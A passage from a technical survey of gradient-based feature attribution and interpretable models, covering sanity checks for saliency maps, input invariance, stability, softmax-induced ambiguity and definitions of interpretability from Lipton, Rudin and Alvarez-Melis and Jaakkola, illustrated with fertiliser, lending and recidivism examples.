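Here $\ell$ measures the mismatch, which for gradient methods is the difference in slopes. The methods differ mainly in which changed inputs they consider.

| Method | Inputs over which it approximates the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Inputs a vanishingly small distance away |
| SmoothGrad | The input with random noise added |
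| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | The input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | The input multiplied by a number very close to 1 |
| SHAP, LIME | The input with some features set to zero |

In the fertiliser model, the slope is 2.5 for the first 80% of the range from 0 to 1 and −5 for the rest, which averages to +1. Integrated Gradients uses this average, while the gradient describes only the doses next to 1. Such differences help explain why methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

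No method can be best everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least the distance between the model and the closest function in the simple class. Bilodeau and colleagues go further for complete and linear methods by showing that the failure occurs in the neighbourhood of the input itself.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects evaluation. Han and colleagues trained networks on life-expectancy and home-loan data, changed the features that each method had ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed, with less change counting as better. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, SHAP and LIME did best when they set those features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise.

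Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that returns the model's weights when the model is itself linear. The gradient does this, but Integrated Gradients returns each weight multiplied by the input. For the lender's applicant with an income of 4 and one missed payment, it returns 8 and −3 instead of the weights 2 and −3. They suggest leaving out the multiplication, but the method would then lose completeness, since 2 and −3 do not add up to the change in score of 5.

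### Giving up an axiom, or reporting it

The theorem doesn't apply to a method that violates one of its axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau see the theorem as a warning about overly general assumptions, and they avoid it by dropping completeness. That alone doesn't make an attribution informative. For a model with a single feature, the partial dependence in their example is just the prediction, so the farmer would see a 1 and learn nothing about the effect of adding fertiliser.

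*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for scoring the internal parts of language models, has neither property. It uses the scores only to decide which parts to keep, so adding the same constant to every score changes their sum but not the selection. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, but experiments are still needed to show whether its scores predict the model's behaviour.

Sarpong and Commey keep the axioms but treat them as part of a specification that researchers should publish with every attribution. Their checklist has ten items, shown here with their example entries for Integrated Gradients on an image classifier.

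| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The model and the score explained | ResNet-50, an image network; score of the predicted class before conversion to a probability |
| What counts as a feature, and how the display alters the numbers | Individual pixels |
| The baseline | The same image, heavily blurred |
| What it means for a feature to be absent | It takes its value from the blurred image |
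| The path or sampling scheme | Straight line, 200 points |
| Axioms satisfied and violated | Satisfies all six |
| Approximation error and randomness | Error below 1%, compared with 2,000 points |
| Whether the map depends on what the model has learned | Passes a test that randomises the weights |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | One score for each |
| Known failure modes | Flat regions; unrealistic images along the path |

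The third item alone can change an attribution's meaning. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most features' attributions. A completed checklist at least lets a reader tell whether two conflicting heat maps were made to answer the same question.

No item covers what the reader should conclude from the attribution, which Bilodeau and colleagues would settle first. A careful report on the fertiliser model could complete the first nine items without stopping the farmer from adding more fertiliser. The tenth might prevent this, because Sarpong and Commey say that interpreting an attribution as the effect of raising a feature by one unit is a failure. They classify this as a mistake about causes in the world, but it is already a mistake about the model, as running the model at a slightly higher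 dose would show.

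## What tests must a gradient map pass beyond the axioms?

Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes a test that randomises the model's weights, along with scores for faithfulness and stability. Satisfying the six axioms does not guarantee a good result on any of these. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, does not use the model, so it produces the same map for every model. It therefore satisfies implementation invariance, and its maps can look as convincing as those of a gradient method. Completeness would exclude the edge detector, but it would also exclude the plain gradient, so researchers needed other tests.

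### Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map cannot help debug a model if it stays the same when the model changes. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers block by block, from the output layer down, and compared the map with the original after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. Separately, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

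They ran the weight tests on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and on smaller networks for images of digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when no learned weights remained. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the bird in one test photograph was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so with a black baseline a black pixel receives 0 whatever the weights are, and the outline of the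 object remains visible. Many published heat maps show absolute values, so a reader could mistake the map of a randomised network for that of a working one.

Adebayo and colleagues also explain how an untrained network can produce a plausible picture. They consider a network that slides one small filter across an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. Take a single row of pixels and a filter that multiplies the left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by 2. A stretch of a long row might look like this:

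| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Where the brightness is even, every ReLU is active and the gradient is 1 in both the bright and dark parts. The two ReLUs at the edge are inactive, which changes the gradients of the four pixels around it. The weights are arbitrary, so the edge in the map comes from the image and the network's architecture, not from training.

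### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images for part of the result. A picture from the MNIST dataset contains only one digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights that digit, but an untrained network may respond to it too, because nothing else is there. Similar maps from the two networks are therefore weak evidence about the method.

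They therefore designed tasks for which trained and untrained networks should produce different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. It highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained network and for one not trained on this task.

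This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It is less reassuring for someone explaining an ordinary photograph of one object, because Adebayo and colleagues found that the map barely changes for such images. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on example pictures rather than similarity scores. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass the revised version.

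Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. A common measure of similarity between maps, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares them patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. For identical patches the factor is 1. For two patches of unrelated noise the covariance is about 0, and so is the factor. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a method that returned fresh random noise every time would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

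They also dispute the assumption that the map should change completely. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. Strong signals in the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of activations, equal in number, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 6% of the time. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful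 map should have changed little.

To compare the randomisation test with a different kind of evidence, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions with the highest attributions in each of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the predicted probability fell. It fell further for guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation than for the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. The experiment does not prove that the reversed ranking is right, because Binder and four co-authors had helped to invent relevance propagation and blurring has its own problems. But their point about noise follows from the formula, not from the experiment. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

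Nauta and colleagues likewise treat the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A method can respond to every weight and still describe the model wrongly. For example, adding 1 to every Integrated Gradients attribution would not change how the attributions respond to randomisation, but it would break completeness.

### Repairs and recent results

Developers can change a method until it responds more strongly to randomisation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents modified versions of gradient times input and relevance propagation, in which traces of the original image fade sooner under randomisation. Given the objection about noise, a stronger response no longer counts as evidence that a method is better.

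Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the test instead. Their first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before the comparison, and randomises the network from the bottom up so that the lower layers keep no learned features. Averaging made gradient methods look less responsive to randomisation, as expected if the objection is right. It also reduced the largest SSIM gap between methods, but only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

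Their second version drops the similarity measure. It sorts the attributions in a map into bins by value, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and compares the trained network's map $e$ with the map $\hat{e}$ of a fully randomised network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Entropy is low when most attributions fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. If 90% of a map's values are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomising the network splits the values equally between the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69. The score is the relative increase, about 1.1. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to have a positive score, because a random network should have less structure to explain. They compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

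The new score misses changes in position, because a histogram does not record where in the image the values are. If randomisation moved every attribution to a different pixel but kept the same set of values, the map would change completely, but the score would be 0.

Recent papers still use the older test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Randomising all its blocks changed the maps greatly, and the rank correlation fell steeply at the final classification layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three feed-forward layers of the image network VGG16. Plain gradient maps kept similarities of 0.19, 0.42 and 0.35 on three measures, so the result depends on the measure even for a single method. The paper cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the scores only as a complementary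 check.

Nauta and colleagues reverse the test for models with a built-in explanation, such as HiT. The experimenter scrambles the explanation inside the model and checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the model was not using the explanation.

### Does the map survive a change of encoding?

A map should change when the model is randomised, but it should stay the same when a transformation of the inputs does not affect the model's predictions. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) call this second requirement input invariance in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*.

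Their transformation adds the same list of constants $m$ to every input. A unit in the first layer computes $z = w^\top x + b$. If its bias becomes $b - w^\top m$, the shift cancels:

$$w^\top(x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b = z.$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the new network $f_2$ satisfies $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient is unchanged as well:

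$$\nabla f_2(x + m) = \nabla f_1(x).$$

Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the shifted input, feature by feature (written $\odot$), and therefore picks up an extra term:

$$(x + m) \odot \nabla f_2(x + m) = x \odot \nabla f_1(x) + m \odot \nabla f_1(x).$$

Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this on a digit classifier by shifting the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Both versions were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation each gave the same map for both versions, but gradient times input did not. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

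The extra term also allows deliberate manipulation. Someone who wants gradient times input to return a chosen picture $s$ for one image can set

$$m_i = \frac{s_i}{\partial f_1/\partial x_i} - x_i$$

wherever the derivative is not zero. Kindermans and colleagues constructed a shift of this kind from a hand-drawn cat. The network's predictions stay exactly as they were for all correspondingly shifted images.

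Integrated Gradients passes or fails depending on the baseline. If the baseline shifts with the data, from $x'$ to $x' + m$, the attributions cannot change, because the distance from baseline to input and the gradients along the line between them stay the same. This is part of the affine scale invariance that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use to characterise the method. In the experiment, a baseline of zeros failed because it stayed at 0 while the black background shifted to −1. A baseline made of the darkest pixel value passed for this shift but failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern, because the baseline was still uniform and did not include the pattern. Both failures come from comparing the input with a different reference point, and an analyst can avoid them by shifting the baseline with the data.

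The gradient also succeeds only for shifts. In the model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, the lender records an applicant's income of 40,000 dollars as 4. The lender could instead subtract 3 from that value, or record the income in dollars, and adjust the weights and bias so that every score stays the same.

| How the model records income | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients, baseline of no income |
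|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of dollars: 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens of thousands above 3: 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Dollars: 40,000 | 0.0002 | 8 | 8 |

The gradient depends on a feature's unit, and gradient times input depends on its zero point. A lender who ranks features by gradient could therefore make income look unimportant by recording it in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. Dembinsky and colleagues include the shift test in their catalogue of measures and count any change in the explanation as unwanted sensitivity. This is fair only if the baseline means the same thing after the shift.

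### Does the map agree with what happens when features are removed?

Completeness compares the attributions with the effect of replacing every feature by its baseline value. Ancona and colleagues extended the comparison to smaller groups. A method satisfies sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i = F(x) - F(x_{S=0}),$$

where $x_{S=0}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. When $n = 1$, each attribution must equal the drop in output from removing that feature alone. A method called occlusion satisfies the second condition automatically, because it computes attributions by removing features one at a time.

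The sensitivity-$n$ conditions for different values of $n$ can contradict each other when features interact, because one number per feature cannot describe an interaction. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so sensitivity-1 requires both attributions to be 1. Removing both features also lowers the output by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires the same attributions to add up to 1.

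Ancona and colleagues state that the methods they compare satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. This condition is right for gradient times input but too strict for Integrated Gradients and occlusion. For $x_1^2 + x_2$ at $(2,1)$, both methods return attributions of 4 and 1, which sum to the correct drop in output for every group of features. An additive model is enough for these two methods.

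Since exact agreement is impossible for most networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For each group size, they removed 100 random groups of features from an input and computed the correlation between the sum of a group's attributions and the change in output. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset, for several networks that classified images or film reviews.

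Occlusion was best for very small groups of features, but its correlation fell as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT captured the joint effect of many features better, and they agreed closely except in a text network that multiplies activations together. All methods gave the same results for a shallow network that scored reviews almost word by word. On Inception v3, the gradient methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. These comparisons date from 2017 and include no transformers, so they are weak evidence about which method suits a current model. The trade-off between small and large groups still applies because it comes from the mathematics.

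A deletion curve tests the ranking of features rather than the size of their attributions. The experimenter removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the score after each step. A steep early fall counts in the method's favour. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, removing pixels in occlusion's order lowered a digit classifier's output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. The recommended method would therefore depend on whether the researcher stopped at 10 pixels or 50.

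Both tests share the problem that made Sundararajan and colleagues turn to axioms. A drop in the score may come from the alteration itself, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Consider the network

$$F = x_1 - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

and suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in all the training data. On such data the output is just $x_1$. Removing $x_2$ from $(1,1)$ lowers the output from 1 to −4, which makes $x_2$ look extremely important. The drop is a real property of the function, but it occurs only for inputs that the model would never meet in normal use.

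Binder and colleagues replaced regions with blurred patches to keep the altered images closer to real ones, and they acknowledge that a different replacement would give different measurements. Sarpong and Commey also list ROAR, a procedure in which the experimenter retrains the model on the altered data. The altered images then resemble the model's training data, but the retrained model is not the one the map was supposed to explain.

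### Does a small change in the input change the map?

Gradient maps can badly violate stability, the requirement that similar inputs receive similar explanations. In 2017, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou reported finding tiny changes to images that altered the maps from several popular methods while the network kept predicting the same class. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary maps with a negligible change in the prediction.

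A change of $\delta$ in the input affects the output and the gradient through different properties of the function. For a smooth model with second-derivative matrix $H$,

$$F(x + \delta) - F(x) \approx \nabla F(x)^\top \delta, \qquad \nabla F(x + \delta) - \nabla F(x) \approx H\delta.$$

An attacker can choose a direction in which the function is nearly flat but strongly curved. For example, the gradient of $F = x_1 + 50x_2^2$ at $(1, 0)$ is $(1, 0)$. Raising $x_2$ to 0.01 increases the output by only 0.005 but changes the gradient to $(1, 1)$, so the second feature goes from appearing irrelevant to appearing as important as the first.

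Smoothing makes the map steadier, but it can also make it wrong. In the fertiliser model, the slope changes from 2.5 to −5 at a dose of 0.8. Doses of 0.79 and 0.81 have almost the same predicted yield, 1.975 and 1.95, but gradients of opposite sign. This jump in the gradient correctly describes the model. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 instead returns about −0.95 and −1.55. These values are much closer together, but the first has the wrong sign, because raising the dose slightly from 0.79 increases the predicted yield.

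Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove a similar trade-off for a property closer to consistency across retraining, which they call "stability". A map is stable in this sense if it changes little when the network is trained on other data from the same source. In one demonstration, they trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same picture. The SmoothGrad maps were more alike than the plain gradient maps, but they differed considerably from each network's own plain gradient map.

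Their upper bound on the difference between training runs shrinks as the noise level $\sigma$ grows, in proportion to

$$\sigma^{-1/(\beta c + 1)},$$

where $\beta$ limits the curvature of the training loss and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. Their introduction gives the improvement as $1/\sigma$, which is more than the theorem supports. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling the noise reduces the bound by a factor of only 1.4. Meanwhile, the bound on the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps grows in proportion to $\sigma$. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for developers who want to find out why a network made a particular mistake, and more for scientists who hope to learn something about the data that does not depend on one training run.

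*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes two conflicting requirements for how a map responds to small changes in the input. The map should stay the same when the change does not affect the decision, but change noticeably when an attacker makes an equally small change that does. A stability score that measures only how much the map changes cannot distinguish these cases. An edge detector would score well, and a map that never changed would get a perfect score.

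Max-sensitivity, which measures the largest change in the map under small changes to the input, may detect little of the damage when a network is randomised. In an experiment in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the network's layers were randomised from the top down. Infidelity, the error in predicting output changes from the attributions, rose sharply from the second or third layer. Max-sensitivity hardly changed, so by that measure the randomised network's explanations were about as good as those of the working one.

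### Does the map show what separates the classes?

A classifier's scores are not yet its predictions. Most classifiers convert the scores $S_1, \ldots, S_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2021 that this step hides part of the scores. If we add the same function $h(x)$ to every score, both the numerator and the denominator gain a factor of $e^{h(x)}$, which cancels. Every probability stays the same for every input, but the gradient of the score changes:

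$$\nabla\bigl(S_c + h\bigr) = \nabla S_c + \nabla h.$$

Since $h$ can be any function, we can give the score any gradient map $G$ at an input $x_0$ by setting $h(x) = \bigl(G - \nabla S_c(x_0)\bigr)^\top x$.

Suppose a lender's classifier has a score of $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4x_3$ for approving a loan and a score of 0 for rejecting it, where $x_3$ is 1 for applicants from a favoured postcode. The gradient of the approval score is $(2, -3, 4)$, which shows that the classifier uses the postcode. If a developer subtracts $4x_3$ from both scores, they become $2x_1 - 3x_2$ and $-4x_3$. The classifier still treats every applicant as before, but the gradient of the approval score is now $(2, -3, 0)$, so the map no longer shows that the postcode matters.

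This problem can arise without anyone tampering with the model. Classifiers usually learn by minimising $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. This quantity depends only on the probabilities, so the training objective does not determine the shared function, which may depend on the architecture and the random starting weights. Implementation invariance does not prevent the problem, because the two lenders' networks compute different scores and the axiom therefore allows different attributions, even though the probabilities are the same. A randomisation test might not reveal it either, since a shared function that depends on the weights changes when the weights do.

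An analyst can remove the shared function by explaining a difference between two scores. In the example, $\nabla S_{\text{approve}} - \nabla S_{\text{reject}}$ is $(2, -3, 4)$ for both versions of the classifier. The same subtraction works for Integrated Gradients because of linearity, and completeness then accounts for the change in the difference between the scores. The gradient of the probability also removes $h$:

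$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_k p_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k).$$

This formula averages the contrasts between class $c$ and all the others, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Its drawback is saturation. With two classes, the contrast is multiplied by $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which is only about 0.001 when the classifier is 99.9% certain.

Explaining a difference also meets the general requirement of contrastivity, which is to answer "why this and not that?" The gradient of a single score does not answer that question. Loan approval has only one alternative, but for a network with a thousand classes, the analyst has to choose the alternative. The evidence for a cabbage butterfly rather than another butterfly may be in the wing markings, while the evidence for a butterfly rather than a leaf may be in the outline.

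## What must a model be like to count as interpretable?

An interpretable model is meant to be its own explanation, so the requirements apply to the model itself. Researchers disagree about what those requirements should be. Two models from families that people usually call interpretable illustrate the disagreement.

One example is a risk score in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). It estimates the probability that police will arrest someone within three years of their release. A learning algorithm called RiskSLIM used data to choose the score's conditions and the points for each.

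| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for a local ordinance, scores 2 and has an estimated risk of 73.1%.

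The other model is an imaginary decision tree with a thousand leaves that predicts arrest from similar records. It contains 999 yes-or-no questions. If the tree is balanced, each prediction uses only about ten of them, because ten questions can separate $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases.

### The whole model, its parts and its training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton considers the transparency of the whole model, its parts and its training algorithm. He calls transparency of the whole model simulatability. A model is simulatable in the strict sense if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.

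The risk score easily passes. For the tree, the answer depends on whether a person must take in all 999 questions or only follow the ten that lead to one prediction. Lipton notes that simulatability may have these two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation for a single prediction. He accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. Ten and 999 questions differ by only about two orders of magnitude, so those limits don't settle whether the tree passes.

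Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Both models pass, since each condition or question is a plain sentence. A linear model with only three features would fail if those features were obscure combinations of other measurements.

A part of a model can be easy to read and still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model that predicts flu may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on its other features. Suppose vaccination halves the risk, from 20% to 10% for old people and from 2% to 1% for young people. If 90% of vaccinated people are old but only 10% of unvaccinated people are, 9.1% of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 3.8% of the unvaccinated. A model that leaves out age would therefore give vaccination a positive weight, which wrongly suggests that vaccination causes flu.

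Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but modern deep networks have no similar guarantee. RiskSLIM comes fairly close, because it finds the best possible score or one near it. Common tree algorithms add one question at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Rudin warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate, so the tree's thousand leaves may result from a poor search rather than a complicated pattern in the data.

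Lipton concludes that no family of models is intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep decision tree. The levels of transparency can also conflict, since a linear model may match a deep network's accuracy only with heavily engineered features that few people understand. He therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in what sense.

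### Constraints chosen for the domain

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, leave that choice to each field of application. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys a domain-specific set of constraints, which make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Training then becomes the problem

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f), \quad \text{subject to InterpretabilityConstraint}(f),$$

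where $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are the training examples, $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models considered, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for a lower penalty.

For trees and other logical models, Rudin uses a penalty on size:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \ \bigl(\text{fraction of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)\bigr).$$

The size of a tree is its number of leaves. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. The thousand-leaf tree has a penalty of 10. A tree with a single leaf, which always predicts the more common of two outcomes, has an error plus penalty of at most $0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51$. No tree with more than 51 leaves can beat that, even if it makes no errors. The thousand-leaf tree could beat it only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.0005, so that an extra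 leaf would be worth adding for a reduction in error of a twentieth of a percentage point.

The risk score solves a similar problem, in which the points $b_j$ must be whole numbers from −10 to 10:

$$\min_{b_1, \ldots, b_p} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Bigl(1 + \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j=1}^{p} b_j x_{i,j}\Bigr)\Bigr) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} 1_{[b_j \neq 0]}.$$

The first term is the usual loss for logistic regression, and the second counts the conditions that receive any points. Whole numbers help the user but make training much harder. With five candidate conditions, there are $21^5$, or about 4 million, possible sets of points, and with twenty there are more than $10^{26}$. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is easier, but according to Rudin this tends to give inaccurate scores.

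Size is one possible constraint, and monotonicity is another. Monotonicity requires the output to move in only one direction as a feature increases. The risk score satisfies this constraint because the total never falls with more arrests and never rises with age. The total is also additive, whereas even a tree with few leaves may violate both constraints. Rudin also gives a list of three rules, one of which predicts arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. That list is sparse but not additive, because the effect of a second offence depends on age.

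The choice of constraints depends on the data. Sparsity usually helps with tables of meaningful features, and Rudin cites the common estimate that people can handle at most $7 \pm 2$ items at once. For photographs, Rudin and colleagues question whether using only a few pixels would make a classifier interpretable, and they prefer case-based networks such as part-prototype models. Even for tables, they do not equate interpretability with sparsity. Rudin notes that a large logical model can still have a small explanation for each prediction, so the thousand-leaf tree might be acceptable where people only need the reasons for individual decisions.

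Rudin also requires that people be able to see the model, a condition unrelated to its structure. She counts even a simple formula as a black box if it is secret. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. Its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The risk score above would be a black box to a defendant who was not allowed to see the table.

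This definition is flexible, but it excludes very little until someone chooses the constraints, and a developer could choose ones that an existing model already satisfies. Rudin and colleagues accept that a solution to their optimisation problem may not be interpretable enough to use, and that the definition may need several rounds of revision with experts. They compare choosing the constraints to choosing a measure of predictive performance. This comparison is imperfect because developers can check predictions against outcomes, but they can't use the optimisation problem to check whether a constraint helped anyone understand the model.

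### Coefficients that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from three reasons why people can read a linear model. Its features correspond to things that someone observed, each weight shows how a feature raises or lowers the output, and the contributions add up without mixing. To keep these advantages in a neural network, they let the weights vary with the input:

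$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

Each $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly the input shows some concept, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit. The concepts can also be the raw features. A neural network computes the coefficients $\theta_i(x)$, and the explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their coefficients.

Without further limits, a model of this form is nearly as flexible as any deep network and no easier to interpret. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the coefficients to change little when the concepts change little. They also require the concepts to be few and interpretable, but leave it to each application to decide what that means. Their definition of an interpretable model therefore relies partly on a notion of interpretability that it doesn't define.

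Limiting how fast the coefficients change does not ensure that they are accurate. For example, with the raw features as concepts, $f = x_1 x_2$ can be written as $x_2 \cdot x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2$. The coefficients are then $(x_2, 0)$, which change no faster than the features, so the model qualifies as interpretable. But the explanation gives $x_2$ a coefficient of 0 for every input, even though $x_2$ affects the output as much as $x_1$ does.

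A penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add during training does detect this error. It compares the gradient of the model with the gradient that the stated coefficients imply:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(f) = \bigl\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \bigr\rVert,$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the inputs. If the concepts are the raw features, the penalty is just the distance between the gradient and the coefficients. At $(1,1)$, the gradient of $x_1 x_2$ is $(1,1)$ and the coefficients are $(1,0)$, so the penalty is 1. Training minimises the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ favours truthful coefficients over accuracy.

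No choice of coefficients would bring the penalty to zero everywhere for $x_1 x_2$. At $(1,1)$ they would have to equal the slopes, 1 and 1, but then the contributions would add up to 2 when the output is 1. With raw features as concepts, the penalty is zero everywhere only if

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient times input must satisfy completeness with a zero baseline, as it does in ReLU networks without biases. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for attributions that add up correctly for a given model, whereas here the developer changes the model until gradient times input adds up correctly.

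However, a zero penalty does not guarantee stability, so developers have to check stability separately. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the coefficients $(1,0)$ where $x_1$ is larger and $(0,1)$ where $x_2$ is larger match the gradient everywhere except where $x_1 = x_2$. But a small move from $(1.01, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$ changes the coefficients from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judge the resulting explanations by three criteria. Explicitness means that people can understand an explanation immediately, which they assess by looking at examples. For faithfulness, they set each coefficient to zero in turn and compare the drop in the predicted probability with the stated relevance. This test would miss the error in $x_1 x_2$, because the coefficient of $x_2$ is already 0 and setting it to 0 changes nothing. For stability, they look for the nearby input $x'$ that gives the largest value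 of

$$\frac{\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x') \rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert}.$$

This value is always 0 for the risk score because the points are constant. The score also has only five concepts, so it qualifies as self-explaining. The tree can take the same form with one concept per leaf, but it would then have a thousand concepts, which is too many to qualify.

### A transparent model that people do not understand

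Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that a model's structure cannot settle the matter alone. They express explainability as

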